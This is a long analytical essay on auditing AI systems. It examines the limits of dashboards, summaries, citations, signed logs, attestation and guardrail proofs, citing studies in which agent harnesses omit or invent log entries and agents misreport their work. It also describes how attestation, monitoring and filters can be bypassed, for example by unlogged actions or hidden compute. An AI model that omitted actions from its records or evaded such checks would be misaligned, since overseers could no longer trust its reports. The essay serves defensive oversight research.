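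Real elections are a better test than mock ones because the votes count. Appel's *Why Voters Should Mark Ballots by Hand* describes research by Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks in a real polling place. Half of the voters did not inspect their printed ballots, and the others looked for an average of 3.9 seconds, which is very little time to check 18 contests. The share who looked was somewhat higher than the 40% who did so without a prompt in the mock election in Ann Arbor. An audit reviewer who signs a decision has more reason to be careful than a voter, because one vote seldom decides an election and many voters may not know that the printout matters.

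For a trained reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's advice, the rates of 7% for pathologists and 8% for cadets are therefore more plausible guides than the 61% of defects that programmers left unfixed. But the 7% and 8% rates count only commission errors. Kahn and colleagues could not measure omission errors, because participants never had a chance to correct an answer without first receiving advice. A reviewer looking at a dashboard that flags nothing is at risk of an omission error, and training failed to reduce omission errors in the flight simulator.

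## Scores, charts and summaries in place of the record

A display can mislead by leaving things out, even when every statement on it is true and every tick is genuine. The dashboard that rounds 99.6% to "100% passed" is a small example. Scores, charts and written summaries leave out much more, and a reviewer who sees only these usually can't tell what is missing.

### Why nobody reads the whole log

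*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives an idea of how long it takes to read what an AI agent did. Two researchers labelled 96 logs from web agents, which click and type on websites to do errands such as finding the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The logs contained 1,177 steps and took about 20 hours to label, or roughly a minute per step. At that rate, a log of 100,000 steps would take 1,700 hours, which is most of a working year.

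Most of that time would go on steps that aren't needed to check the agent's final answer. The researchers judged that only 297 of the 1,177 steps (25%) were needed. The rest were things like loading homepages, scrolling and abandoned searches.

One developer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) no longer aimed to understand AI-written code line by line, and instead wanted systems that people could diagnose and reconstruct when needed, using logs and visualisations. In the accompanying survey, 23 of 50 respondents wanted support with standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

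A table of totals is also better than the full log for checking whether an AI system treats different groups fairly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers have to look at many decisions together to judge this. Someone who read a bank's loan refusals one at a time might find each defensible and never notice that one group was refused twice as often.

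A selection of steps that suits one question may be useless for another. Zhang and colleagues wanted to help people check an agent's answer, so they left out failed attempts, pages blocked by a login, and repeated tries that found nothing new. That is sensible for someone checking whether the apartment is the cheapest. But a safety reviewer might want to know whether the agent tried to get past a login it had no permission to use, and the omitted steps would contain that evidence.

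Software also makes mistakes when it selects evidence. Zhang and colleagues' system, HANSEL, uses a language model to choose which pages a person should look at. It missed about 29 of the 211 pages that the researchers had marked as evidence and chose about 45 that they had not marked. Some of the passages it highlighted came from the model's own reasoning and were not on the page. A person can recognize an irrelevant page by reading it, but has to check the full log to find a missing one.

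### A pooled score of 0.654

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example of a correct score from which a reader learns very little. The score comes from a benchmark that Zhao helped to build, which tests methods for spotting AI agents with more access than their task requires, such as an agent that can email anyone although its job involves only one lawyer. The benchmark contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. One of the methods it tests flags any configuration that breaks at least one of five rules based on published security guidance.

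The benchmark scores each method with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

The combined rule scores 0.654 over all the configurations. Zhao compares this with a trivial method that flags everything. Since that method never misses, its score depends only on *p*, the share of configurations that really do have too much access:

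F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

Solving this for *p* gives the last column of the table. Most of the sources are named after the agent software or test set they come from.

| Source | Combined rule | Flag everything | Share with too much access |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | 0.411 | 0.154 | 8% |
| CrewAI | 0.448 | 0.388 | 24% |
| SWE-agent | 0.570 | 0.574 | 40% |
| MCP | 0.644 | 0.654 | 49% |
| InjecAgent | 0.961 | 0.750 | 60% |
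| Synthetic | 0.842 | 0.763 | 62% |
| All | 0.654 | 0.601 | 43% |

MCP is the only source on which the rule's score is close to the pooled score, and there the rule does slightly worse than flagging everything. A company whose agents resemble those from n8n should expect a score nearer 0.411, if the result carries over at all.

Separate scores for each source can also mislead unless the scores of trivial methods appear beside them. The rule scores lowest on n8n, but that is also where it improves most on flagging everything (by 0.26). It scores highest on InjecAgent (0.961), where a method that looks only at the order of the declarations in a configuration scores a perfect 1.000. The rule's score on InjecAgent therefore reflects how the dataset was put together, and is little evidence of whether the rule can recognise excessive access.

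The definition of too much access varies by source. For three sources, a language model judged the configurations. For SWE-agent, the label depends on whether an agent had access that it never used, and the synthetic configurations contain planted faults. The pooled score averages across these definitions.

Zhao's script reproduces all these numbers exactly, so neither rerunning the test nor checking a signature over the results would reveal anything wrong with 0.654. Whether the number misleads depends on its label. A buyer who reads "Detects excessive access with a score of 0.654" may expect about that score on their own agents, which the record does not support. The benchmark's software includes an instruction to read the results source by source.

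Suppose a chatbot gave four harmful answers to 1,000 prompts in a safety test, and all four were among the 20 prompts about self-harm. The overall rate is 0.4%, but the rate for self-harm is 20%. A company deciding whether to offer the chatbot to teenagers needs the second figure. Schnabl and colleagues' protocol for attested audits outputs one aggregated number, so an outsider could not work out the rate for self-harm unless the auditor had tested that topic separately.

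### Whether charts persuade people

Tal and Wansink (2016) argued in *Blinded with Science* that charts persuade people merely by looking scientific. They gave about 60 people a short text about a new drug, and some of them also saw a simple bar chart that repeated figures from the text. Of those who saw the chart, 97% believed the drug worked, compared with 68% of those who saw only the text.

Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, failed to replicate this in four experiments with 623 participants in total. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to help people understand how well the drug worked, though probably only a little. The replications were much larger than the original experiment, so their result deserves more weight. Charts could still persuade people under some narrower conditions.

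So there is little reason to worry that an audit dashboard will win undeserved trust just because it has charts. It matters more whether a chart lets people see the difference they are looking for. Suppose a dashboard shows pass rates by topic as bars, with 1,000 answers per topic, and the bar for 100% is 10 centimetres tall. The bar for 99.6% is 0.4 millimetres shorter, and most people would take the two for equal. A chart of harmful answers per topic would show a bar for the topic with four and no bar for the topic with none.

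### Agents' accounts of their own work

An agent usually finishes a task by giving its user an answer and a short account of how it reached that answer. Zhang and colleagues warn that this account may not match what the agent did. For example, the agent may report that a product meets all the user's requirements when it never applied the right filters and missed a better product. The user can discover this only by checking the log or repeating the search.

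In one log, an agent had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia. Its recorded reasoning included "Answering using domain knowledge", meaning it had not taken the answer from any page it visited. The answer could still have been right, but there was no evidence to check. HANSEL would show no evidence pages for such an answer, which is a useful warning.

HANSEL is meant to make checking easier. It opens the pages the agent relied on, with the agent's filters and search terms still in place, and highlights the important parts in red. The pages are live, so a user who sees that the agent searched the wrong town can correct it and look at the new results.

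Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL with 14 people, who each checked an agent's answers to eight tasks. They used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary chat window with links to the pages the agent had visited for the other four. Participants could see the full log in both. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the right answer whether or not the agent had found it.

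| | Ordinary links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted the right answer when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Submitted the right answer when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |
| Average time on correctly completed tasks | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |

HANSEL clearly saved time, but there is little evidence that it helped people catch errors. They corrected 68% of the wrong answers with it and 61% without it, a difference of two answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly either, although a study of 14 people could easily be too small to detect a modest improvement.

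With HANSEL, participants' confidence rose much more clearly than their accuracy. Their accuracy did improve somewhat, so a little of the extra confidence may have been deserved, but they still failed to correct nine of the 28 wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants mainly checked whether the agent had taken the steps they expected, without looking closely at whether those steps were right.

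People also tended to stay with the evidence HANSEL had chosen. They never left its window in half of the tasks they completed correctly with it, compared with two of 42 with ordinary links. This explains much of the time saved, but it also means a person may never see a page that HANSEL failed to select.

These participants were probably more careful than most users, because a researcher was present throughout and they had been told to submit a correct answer. An audit reviewer may be just as careful, but audit logs can be far longer than the study's, which averaged 12 steps.

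### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can get every number right and still make the finding sound broader than it is. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that went further than the original, as when "the treatment was effective in this trial" becomes "the treatment is effective".

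Most of the models overgeneralised even when asked to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. The difference in frequency is smaller than the difference in odds. If 20% of the human summaries had contained a broad generalisation, the same odds ratio would imply about 55% of the models' summaries, which is less than three times as many.

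All of these models are well over a year old, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to current ones. But the problem may not have gone away by itself, because the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones.

Audit reports, like scientific papers, depend on qualifications about who or what was tested. Suppose an auditor writes that the March version of a chatbot gave harmful answers to four of 1,000 prompts in English. A summary might reduce this to "the chatbot rarely gives harmful answers". This is easier to read, but it also covers other versions and languages. A board member who relies on this summary would be accepting a broader claim than the record supports, and nobody could confirm that claim from the log.

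### Citations and links that few people open

One remedy is to link to sources so that readers can check them, but a link may also make a claim look more trustworthy to people who never follow it.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust in a chatbot's answers. They had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, while others saw one or five with each answer. For some of those who saw citations, the links were random ones taken from other people's questions.

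Answers without citations got an average trust rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five citations could be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and other factors, Ding and colleagues estimated that a relevant citation raised trust by 0.39 points. The gain was 0.27 points smaller if the citation was random.

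That leaves a gain of about 0.13 points for random citations. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their evidence for this is weak. The two estimates have standard errors of about 0.09 each, so this gain could well be zero. The true uncertainty is larger, because the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people. The experiment better supports the less alarming conclusion that citations raise trust a little and that people respond at least partly to whether the citations are relevant.

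So few people looked at the citations that it is harder to explain how they could respond to relevance. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Checking meant just moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so someone could count as having checked a source without reading any of it. Only 83 of the 197 people who saw citations ever checked one.

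People who checked citations gave lower trust ratings, and those who checked a random citation trusted the answer no more than people who had seen no citation. Ding and colleagues take the lower ratings as a sign that doubtful people are more likely to check. Seeing an irrelevant address may also have put some people off, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. After checking a random citation, participants trusted the chatbot's later answers as much as before. But in an audit, a reviewer who finds that one dashboard link leads to an unrelated log entry has good reason to doubt the other links too.

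Outside experiments, people seem to open sources even less often. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports on the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI-written summary above the results. When a summary appeared, they clicked a link in it on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. Without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

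The 1% is probably a little too low. Pew Research Center counted clicks on only the first three links in each summary, and it reconstructed the summaries by repeating the searches in April, by which time some may have changed. The figures also don't prove that the summaries caused people to click less. Summaries appeared far more often for long searches and for questions, and people who ask a question may be satisfied with a short answer anyway.

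Most of those searches were also not worth checking, since someone looking up a film's release date loses very little by trusting the summary. The 1% is a poor estimate of how often audit reviewers would open a log, but it does show that people can have the source one click away and almost never use it. Before relying on the links in a dashboard, a safety board should find out whether anyone has opened them and compared the log entries with the figures.

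## What a valid signature does not show

Suppose a member of the safety board opens the log behind the dashboard and finds that the signature is valid and every figure on the dashboard matches the entries. Neither the signature nor the comparison shows whether the log's entries about the chatbot are accurate.

### Integrity, origin, completeness and truth

People who call a record "verified" may have any of four properties in mind.

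| Property | Meaning for an audit log | Does a valid seal support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the entries since the signing | Yes |
| Origin | The holder of a particular key signed the entries | Yes, while the key stays secret |
| Completeness | Every event that belongs in the log is there | No |
| Truth | Each entry describes what happened | No |

A valid signature does not show that a record is true or complete, and the people who write standards for signed records acknowledge this. IETF's *RFC 9943*, an internet standard for public registers of signed statements about software, warns that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer". Issuers can make false statements, or register some statements and withhold others. C2PA (2025), an industry coalition whose standard attaches signed histories to photos and videos, likewise explains that a valid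 history is well formed, untampered and from a trusted signer, but not necessarily true or complete. In American courts, a party can similarly use hash values to authenticate data copied from a device, but according to *The Reliability and Rationale of FRE 902(14)*, the other side can still object that the contents are hearsay.

Completeness is the easiest of the four to misjudge, because a hash chain does reveal deletions from the middle of a log, and anyone who kept a copy of a later link can tell when the newest entries are missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a recorder for AI agents that regularly publishes hashes of its log on a public blockchain. The recorder detected every edit, deletion and reordering in the tests, with no false alarms. The paper still explicitly lists completeness as a "non-goal", since the recorder can protect only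 the events that reach it. The recorder also cannot guarantee that anything written after an attacker has taken over the machine is true.

An entry can also be true but lack the detail an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records an agent's call to a database but leaves out the query and the data returned. An auditor can tell that the agent called the database, but not whether the call broke a rule.

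### Records lost in a crash

A signed log can lose entries without anyone being dishonest. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, imagines an agent that asks permission to refund $450. The permission service approves the refund and the agent pays it. A moment later, the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. After the restart, the hash chain still verifies because it is missing only entries from the end, but it has no record that the refund was approved.

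Shaw then produced this outcome on purpose, using a database setting that confirms a write before the data is safely on disk. Across five runs, crashes lost seven decisions that the service had already sent out, at least one in each run. All the chains still verified. The test program found the losses by comparing the chain with its own list of the answers it had received.

With safer settings, a service that stored each decision before answering lost none of the decisions it had returned in 70 runs covering 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests. But it stored 287 decisions that never reached the requesting program and 4,548 that arrived after the program's two-second deadline. An auditor therefore cannot take a recorded approval as proof that the action went ahead. The safer design was also slow on the one laptop Shaw used, where a single customer could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions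 per second.

### The two-worlds argument

Zhao proves that no seal can close this kind of gap. The proof concerns claims that every action of some kind complied with a policy, such as "a person approved every external email the agent sent in March". An auditor reads the available records and judges the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. The auditor's rule for deciding is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

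The proof compares two possible histories of March:

- In one world, the agent sends emails A and B, and a person approved both. The claim is true.
- In the other world, the agent sends A and B with approval, then sends C without approval and leaves C out of its log. The claim is false.

The log contains A and B in both worlds, so an auditor who has only the log must return the same verdict in both. The only sound verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the world with C and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world without it.

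The same reasoning applies to any set of records. If the audited party could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing any record that somebody else keeps, no sound rule applied to those records can return "supported". A signature makes no difference, because it covers A and B in both worlds and is valid in both. Giving an outsider a copy of the log's latest hash does not help either, since that hash also covers only the entries the agent wrote.

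Contradicting the claim is much easier. It takes only one email that was certainly sent and does not appear in a complete list of approvals, even if most other records are missing.

The proof is short and follows almost directly from the definition of a sound rule, so its importance depends on whether that definition is the right one. A sound rule must be right in every possible world, however unlikely. Auditors usually accept less, and Zhao leaves out the sampling and judgements of importance that a professional audit would include. A firm with competent engineers and nothing to gain from hiding emails has probably logged nearly all of them, and a reader can accept the proof and still believe such a firm. But the proof does show that the reader's confidence that nothing is missing depends on trusting the writer of the log, and that a stronger signature adds nothing to that confidence.

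Zhao also assumes that the audited party may leave out actions but never invents them. Later experiments show that agent software can do both. Allowing invented entries would weaken a contradiction that depends on the agent's own entry, because that email might never have been sent. The claim would be no easier to support.

### Three emails in the log and four at the gateway

Zhao illustrates the argument with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before it goes out, and the approval must name the recipient and the file. Three separate systems keep records. The agent keeps a log, an authorisation server stores the approvals, and a mail gateway records every external email that passes through it.

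The agent's log has a hash chain and a signature, and both verify. The log contains three emails with attachments, but the gateway's record for the same account contains four.

The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, or the log may have dropped the entry. A person may also have used the same account. The authorisation server holds no approval for this email, but the policy covers only what the agent sent, so the verdict is "undecidable" until someone finds out whether the agent sent it. Zhao recommends that the gateway record the program that sends each email, which would answer this question next time.

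Another email in the same case shows why an agent should not keep the only record of the approvals it receives. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, under a named employee's account, but the authorisation server has no matching approval. If the server's list is complete, this one email is enough to contradict the claim that a person approved everything in the way the policy requires. An auditor with only the agent's log might have accepted the confirmation.

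Missing evidence can also make a firm look worse than it is. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour had disappeared during a move to new storage. Zhao argues that the auditor should not report a violation here, since the approval may have existed, but should report the lost log as a separate failing.

### Who writes an agent's record

No agent ran in that case, so it doesn't show how often real logs are wrong. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide measurements in *Hearsay*. They studied harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools, runs the agent and usually writes the record of what it did. They call a record "hearsay" if the only evidence for it comes from the harness that wrote it.

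They first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept an append-only log that the harness alone writes. This agrees with Seyedkazemi Ardebili's review of eleven recording tools, none of which made its stored records tamper-evident, but this test was stricter because a harness that signed its own log would still have failed.

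Language models did this examination and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company reached the same verdict on 15 of the 16 frameworks and gave the other partial credit. People re-judged a sample of verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26 of 33, just under the 80% standard Dai and colleagues had set. Nobody did this check for the property that matters here. The examination did not cover closed products such as Claude Code.

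Dai and colleagues then gave one harness a hash chain and had it write false records during 28 runs. Half of the records left out something the model had written, and half included something it had not. The hash chain had to verify on all 28, and did, because the harness computed it over whatever the harness wrote.

A more surprising gap was one that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 SWE-agent records lacked tool calls that the model had made. These records contain nothing false and appear complete. Across all five harnesses tested, 33 of 365 unaltered records (9%) had faults that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.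 Unaltered records from most harnesses were therefore usually sound, but nobody could tell from a record alone whether it was an exception.

### Whether readers notice an altered record

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader can catch a false record by looking for details that do not fit. They altered 115 records in one place each and mixed the altered copies with the clean originals. Three language models and 20 people judged the records. Three of the people read each copy, and the majority decided.

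| Reader | Called an altered copy altered | Called a clean original altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

The panel did better than guessing, but its warnings would be of little use if altered records were uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 records had been altered, the panel would at these rates flag 37 of them, along with 90 unaltered records, so about seven in ten of its warnings would be false.

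These rates apply to careful alterations, and clumsier ones would be easier to notice. Dai and colleagues used only changes that a strong model, given both versions side by side, could not detect more often than chance. The people were volunteers the researchers knew, and a professional investigator might do better. Stronger models might also do better, at least with entries that describe events that never happened. In a separate test on the falsely written records, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised all 14 invented passages when asked directly whether the record was faithful.

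The models did not reliably detect omissions. Asked the same question, Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro objected to 8 of 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones, so its objections were no help in identifying omissions. One would expect this from the two-worlds argument, though a real omission can leave signs that something is missing, which the logs in the proof never contain.

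The models were much better at finding out what had gone wrong in a run. With the record, they named the fault the agent was working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the finished code. But they overrated their evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 classified about 87% of its cited passages as resting on more than the agent's own words, but only 69% did. The other two models were further off. A safety board that asks a language model to read an audit log should therefore discount the model's account of how well supported its findings are.

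### A second writer

A second writer is a party outside the audited system's control that keeps its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues built one for AI agents. A harness has to send messages to a model and act on a computer, so they recorded the traffic at both points in a ledger that the harness could not alter. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. It counted entries found only in the ledger as omissions, and entries found only in the harness's record as inventions or changes.

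The cleanest test used comparison rules that were all fixed before the runs. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of the clean records, but these were real gaps left by SWE-agent. Two more harnesses, tested later under the same rules, brought the totals to 116 of 122 alterations and no false alarms on 140 clean records. With no false alarms in 140, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. Even then, if 100 of 1,000 records had been altered, the comparison would flag about 95 of them and at most about 19 of the 900 clean ones.

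In an earlier test, the comparison flagged 109 of 115 alterations, but under the rules written beforehand it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. Harnesses legitimately add some text, and the rules did not yet allow for all of it. Dai and colleagues then wrote further exceptions, which left only one clean record flagged, but they had already read the records by then. An auditor who sets up a second writer for an unfamiliar harness should expect similar false alarms at first.

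They also gave a language model the rules and had it try to get fabrications past the comparison. It succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts, all through the same gap. A one-line fix stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

The ledger has no independent check on the instructions that a harness writes for the model. It also holds only the exit code from the last tool output of a run, because that output never goes back to the model, so a change to the rest of it can go unnoticed. A harness can also give the model the same false result that it writes in its record, in which case the recorded traffic is false too. When Dai and colleagues tested this, the part of the ledger that tracked the computer itself revealed all 11 false results, which is why the ledger records activity on the computer as well as traffic with the model.

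Anyone relying on the record also has to trust the ledger's operator. Dai and colleagues assumed the operator was honest, then tested that assumption by retrieving the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, which matched the ledger exactly. This check works when the audited party is a customer of the model provider, but if the provider itself is being audited, its copies are not independent evidence.

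These results come from five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks of at most seven minutes each. A longer-running agent with access to email and payments would need records from more places. A program did the comparison. When Dai and colleagues gave the language models the ledger along with the record, the models got no better at naming the fault. Nobody tested whether the models would have used the ledger to find alterations.

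### What attestation adds and assumes

Attestation can provide some evidence that a record is complete. If protected hardware attests that a particular program ran, and anyone can check in its public code that it logs every exchange, a reader can rule out that the program was designed to skip entries. The reader still relies on the hardware and code working correctly, and on there being no way to bypass them.

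Gloria Z (2026) examines these dependencies in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Whoever controls the hardware maker's keys could issue a valid attestation for a program that never ran. The attestation must also cover everything that affects the program's behaviour. Otherwise, someone could switch off the logging by changing a setting that isn't included in the attested hash. Gloria Z considers this kind of incomplete coverage perhaps the most likely failure.

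An attacker with physical access to the machine can also defeat the protection on recent Intel and AMD processors. Researchers showed this in 2025, and SecurityWeek reported that it also undermines attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. Intel (2025) replied that its protection is not meant to withstand such attacks, and AMD took the same position. That limit is reasonable for a customer who rents a computer from a large cloud company and worries about a dishonest administrator. It is less reassuring when a regulator audits a company that owns its data centre, because that company has both a motive to deceive and physical access to the machines.

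Even perfect attestation covers only the machine that produced it. The operator could start a second virtual machine on the same hardware, with no logging, and the first machine's attestation would stay valid. This is the two-worlds problem again, applied to a whole computer instead of an email. Gloria Z estimates that in a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, a hidden 1% of the capacity would take about 100 days to reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a proposed treaty on AI training. She lists power readings, network monitoring and random challenges as ways to reduce how much could be hidden, but considers the problem unsolved.

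### Proof that a safety filter ran

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use attestation for a narrower purpose, to show users that an agent's guardrail is running. A guardrail is a filter that checks an agent's answers or actions against safety rules. Someone who chats with an agent on another company's server cannot otherwise tell whether the advertised guardrail is switched on. In their system, a public program containing the guardrail runs inside an enclave and passes messages to and from the developer's private agent. Each answer comes with an attestation that ties the answer to the question and to the hash of the public program.

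Checking the proof took about five milliseconds and detected every modified guardrail, attestation and answer in 210 trials. Answers took 25% to 38% longer to generate with the enclave than without it.

The guardrail was much less reliable than the proof. The guardrail, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of unsafe messages in a standard test set, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. At that rate, about 46 of every 100 unsafe messages would pass, and each could carry a valid proof that the guardrail had run. A dishonest developer could make this worse, since the guardrail's code is public and the developer can look for answers that it lets through. Jin and colleagues therefore warn that their proof "should not yet be interpreted or advertised as proof of safety".

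In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the filter model, Llama Guard 3, ran on an outside service instead of inside the enclave. The attested program sent each message to that service. The attestation shows that the program sent the message, but the user has to trust the service for everything after that. Jin and colleagues disclose this and let users decide which outside services to trust.

Jin and colleagues did not test how people would interpret the proof, so nobody knows how often people would misread it. Most people misread the browser padlock, which suggests the problem could be common. Users also cannot be expected to study a guardrail's code. Jin and colleagues hope that researchers will agree on which guardrails are good enough, and that users will insist on those. A display could help by showing the guardrail's measured error rate beside the proof that it ran.

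### When the display is right and the record is wrong

A signed log can be missing entries, so a reviewer who checks a dashboard against it may wrongly blame the dashboard for a mismatch. Suppose the dashboard of the firm in Zhao's case takes its figures from the mail gateway and shows four external emails, while the signed log contains three. A reviewer who relied on the log would attribute the fourth email to a display error. An engineer who then changed the dashboard to match the log would remove the only visible sign that the log was missing an email.

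If the page presents four emails as the log's total, it diverges from the record, even though the number is correct. If it names the gateway as the source, it does not diverge, and the reviewer can see that the two records disagree. A valid signature does not show which record is right. Judging that requires knowing who wrote each one and what it could have missed. The gateway records every email that passes through it but may not identify who used the account, while the agent's log names the agent but includes only what the agent chose to write down.

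Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. Zhao wants official guidance to call for a named second writer for every kind of action with serious consequences, and for regular comparison of the two records. The second record should hold only the fields needed for the comparison, because a full copy of everything an agent handles would itself be a privacy risk. For a test of 1,000 prompts, the computer that hosts the chatbot could simply count the requests it receives. If the signed log had 1,000 entries and the host had counted 1,012 requests, the safety board could ask about the twelve missing from the log.

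## When relying on a display is justified

People rely on clocks, bank statements and laboratory reports without inspecting what lies behind them, and they are usually right to. A reviewer who reads a dashboard and leaves the signed log closed may be right to as well. The case against doing so is a short argument:

1. The seal covers the record.
2. Separate software produces the display.
3. The reader sees only the display.
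4. So the reader's belief about the record is no better supported than the claim that this software is reliable.

This conclusion still allows the belief to be justified. It means only that a strong signature does not make the belief strong.

### Objections to the premises

An operator can sign the template and the rounding rule along with the record, as W3C advises, which leaves less for the software to get wrong. But a program on the reader's computer still has to turn the signed bytes into an image, and the signature does not cover that image.

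The same program can check the signature and draw the page, and the result of the check can still disagree with the text shown, as it did in OpenPGP.js. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the software being separate, only on the weaker premise that a display can be wrong when the check is right.

The claim that the reader sees only the display is harder to defend. A reviewer may also know that someone compared last year's dashboard with its log, or that a rival company has a copy of the log and would gladly publicise a mismatch. Such facts support the reviewer's belief by giving reasons to think the software is reliable, as the argument requires. Other knowledge supports the belief directly. A reviewer who knows that 95 audits in 100 are sound has good reason to expect this one to be sound before seeing any display, and would still have that reason if the dashboard turned out to be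 worthless.

As it stands, then, the conclusion is false. A more accurate version is that the display adds no more support than its reliability warrants.

### Relying on other people's word

If people had to test a dashboard's software before they could justifiably rely on it, the same standard would rule out most of what anyone knows. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a person can be justified in believing something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it.

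Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced. If they could not know things by relying on colleagues, nobody would know the result. Hardwig also thought that people who insist on judging everything for themselves end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A board member who personally regraded a chatbot's answers might well do worse than the evaluator.

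So there can't be a general rule that people must check whatever they rely on. But Hardwig's defence doesn't cover some dashboards, because a chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. If the reviewer relies on the dashboard's operator, the operator relies on the developers, and the developers never compared the dashboard with a log, nobody in the chain has evidence that the two match.

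Hardwig also allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Bad faith matters less among experts, who can test one another's arguments. The reader of a dashboard is in the layperson's position, and a company that runs the dashboard for its own audit has an interest in what it shows. The reader can ask a second expert about the first but then depends on the second expert too, as Hardwig concedes.

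The philosophers Simion and Willard-Kyle argue that people are entitled to trust someone to do something without any positive reason, as long as a norm requires that person to do it and nothing counts against the trust. This supports trusting an independent auditor who has a professional duty to report accurately. It gives less support for trusting a company that reports on itself, because the conflict of interest counts against the trust from the start.

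Hardwig also claimed that a layperson's reasons for deferring to an expert are not evidence for what the expert believes. Almassi (2007) rejects this claim in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* but keeps the point about dependence. Almassi's position is easier to defend because scientists routinely rely on other scientists' reports. If those reports were not evidence, few chains of experts would end with anyone who had enough evidence. If a report is evidence, its strength depends on how reliable the reporter is, and the same goes for a display.

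### Microscopes

Instruments raise a similar objection, because people learn from them without being able to check every image against the thing itself. Hacking reports in *Representing and Intervening* that the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen thought people see through some telescopes but not through microscopes, because astronauts could go to Jupiter and look at its moons, but nobody can shrink to the size of a paramecium and look at one.

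Ian Hacking disagreed, first in a 1981 essay and then in the book. Biologists can act on what they see, for instance by injecting fluid into one part of a cell and watching that part change. They also compare instruments. Small dark spots in blood platelets appear under both electron and fluorescence microscopes, which work on different physical principles, and it would be a preposterous coincidence if both produced the same false spots. Hacking's third argument is that people can draw a large grid with labelled squares, shrink it, and look at it under a microscope. The squares and labels look as they did in the drawing, so the microscope shows a known design correctly.

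By van Fraassen's test, a dashboard is more like the telescope, because someone with access can open the log. Hacking's arguments also apply. Someone can change a copy of the log and see whether the total changes, compare the total with one from unrelated software, or load a log whose contents they already know. A reader who knows that people have made these checks has a much better reason to rely on the dashboard than one who has only used it for years.

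The comparison with microscopes has two weak points. Two dashboards that draw on the same faulty database will agree even when both are wrong, so their agreement is not evidence that they are accurate. A dishonest developer can also write software that displays test logs correctly and real ones falsely, whereas a microscope cannot treat a test grid differently from a cell. Hacking's arguments work best when nobody is trying to deceive the viewer.

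### A driver who tests a fuel gauge by reading it

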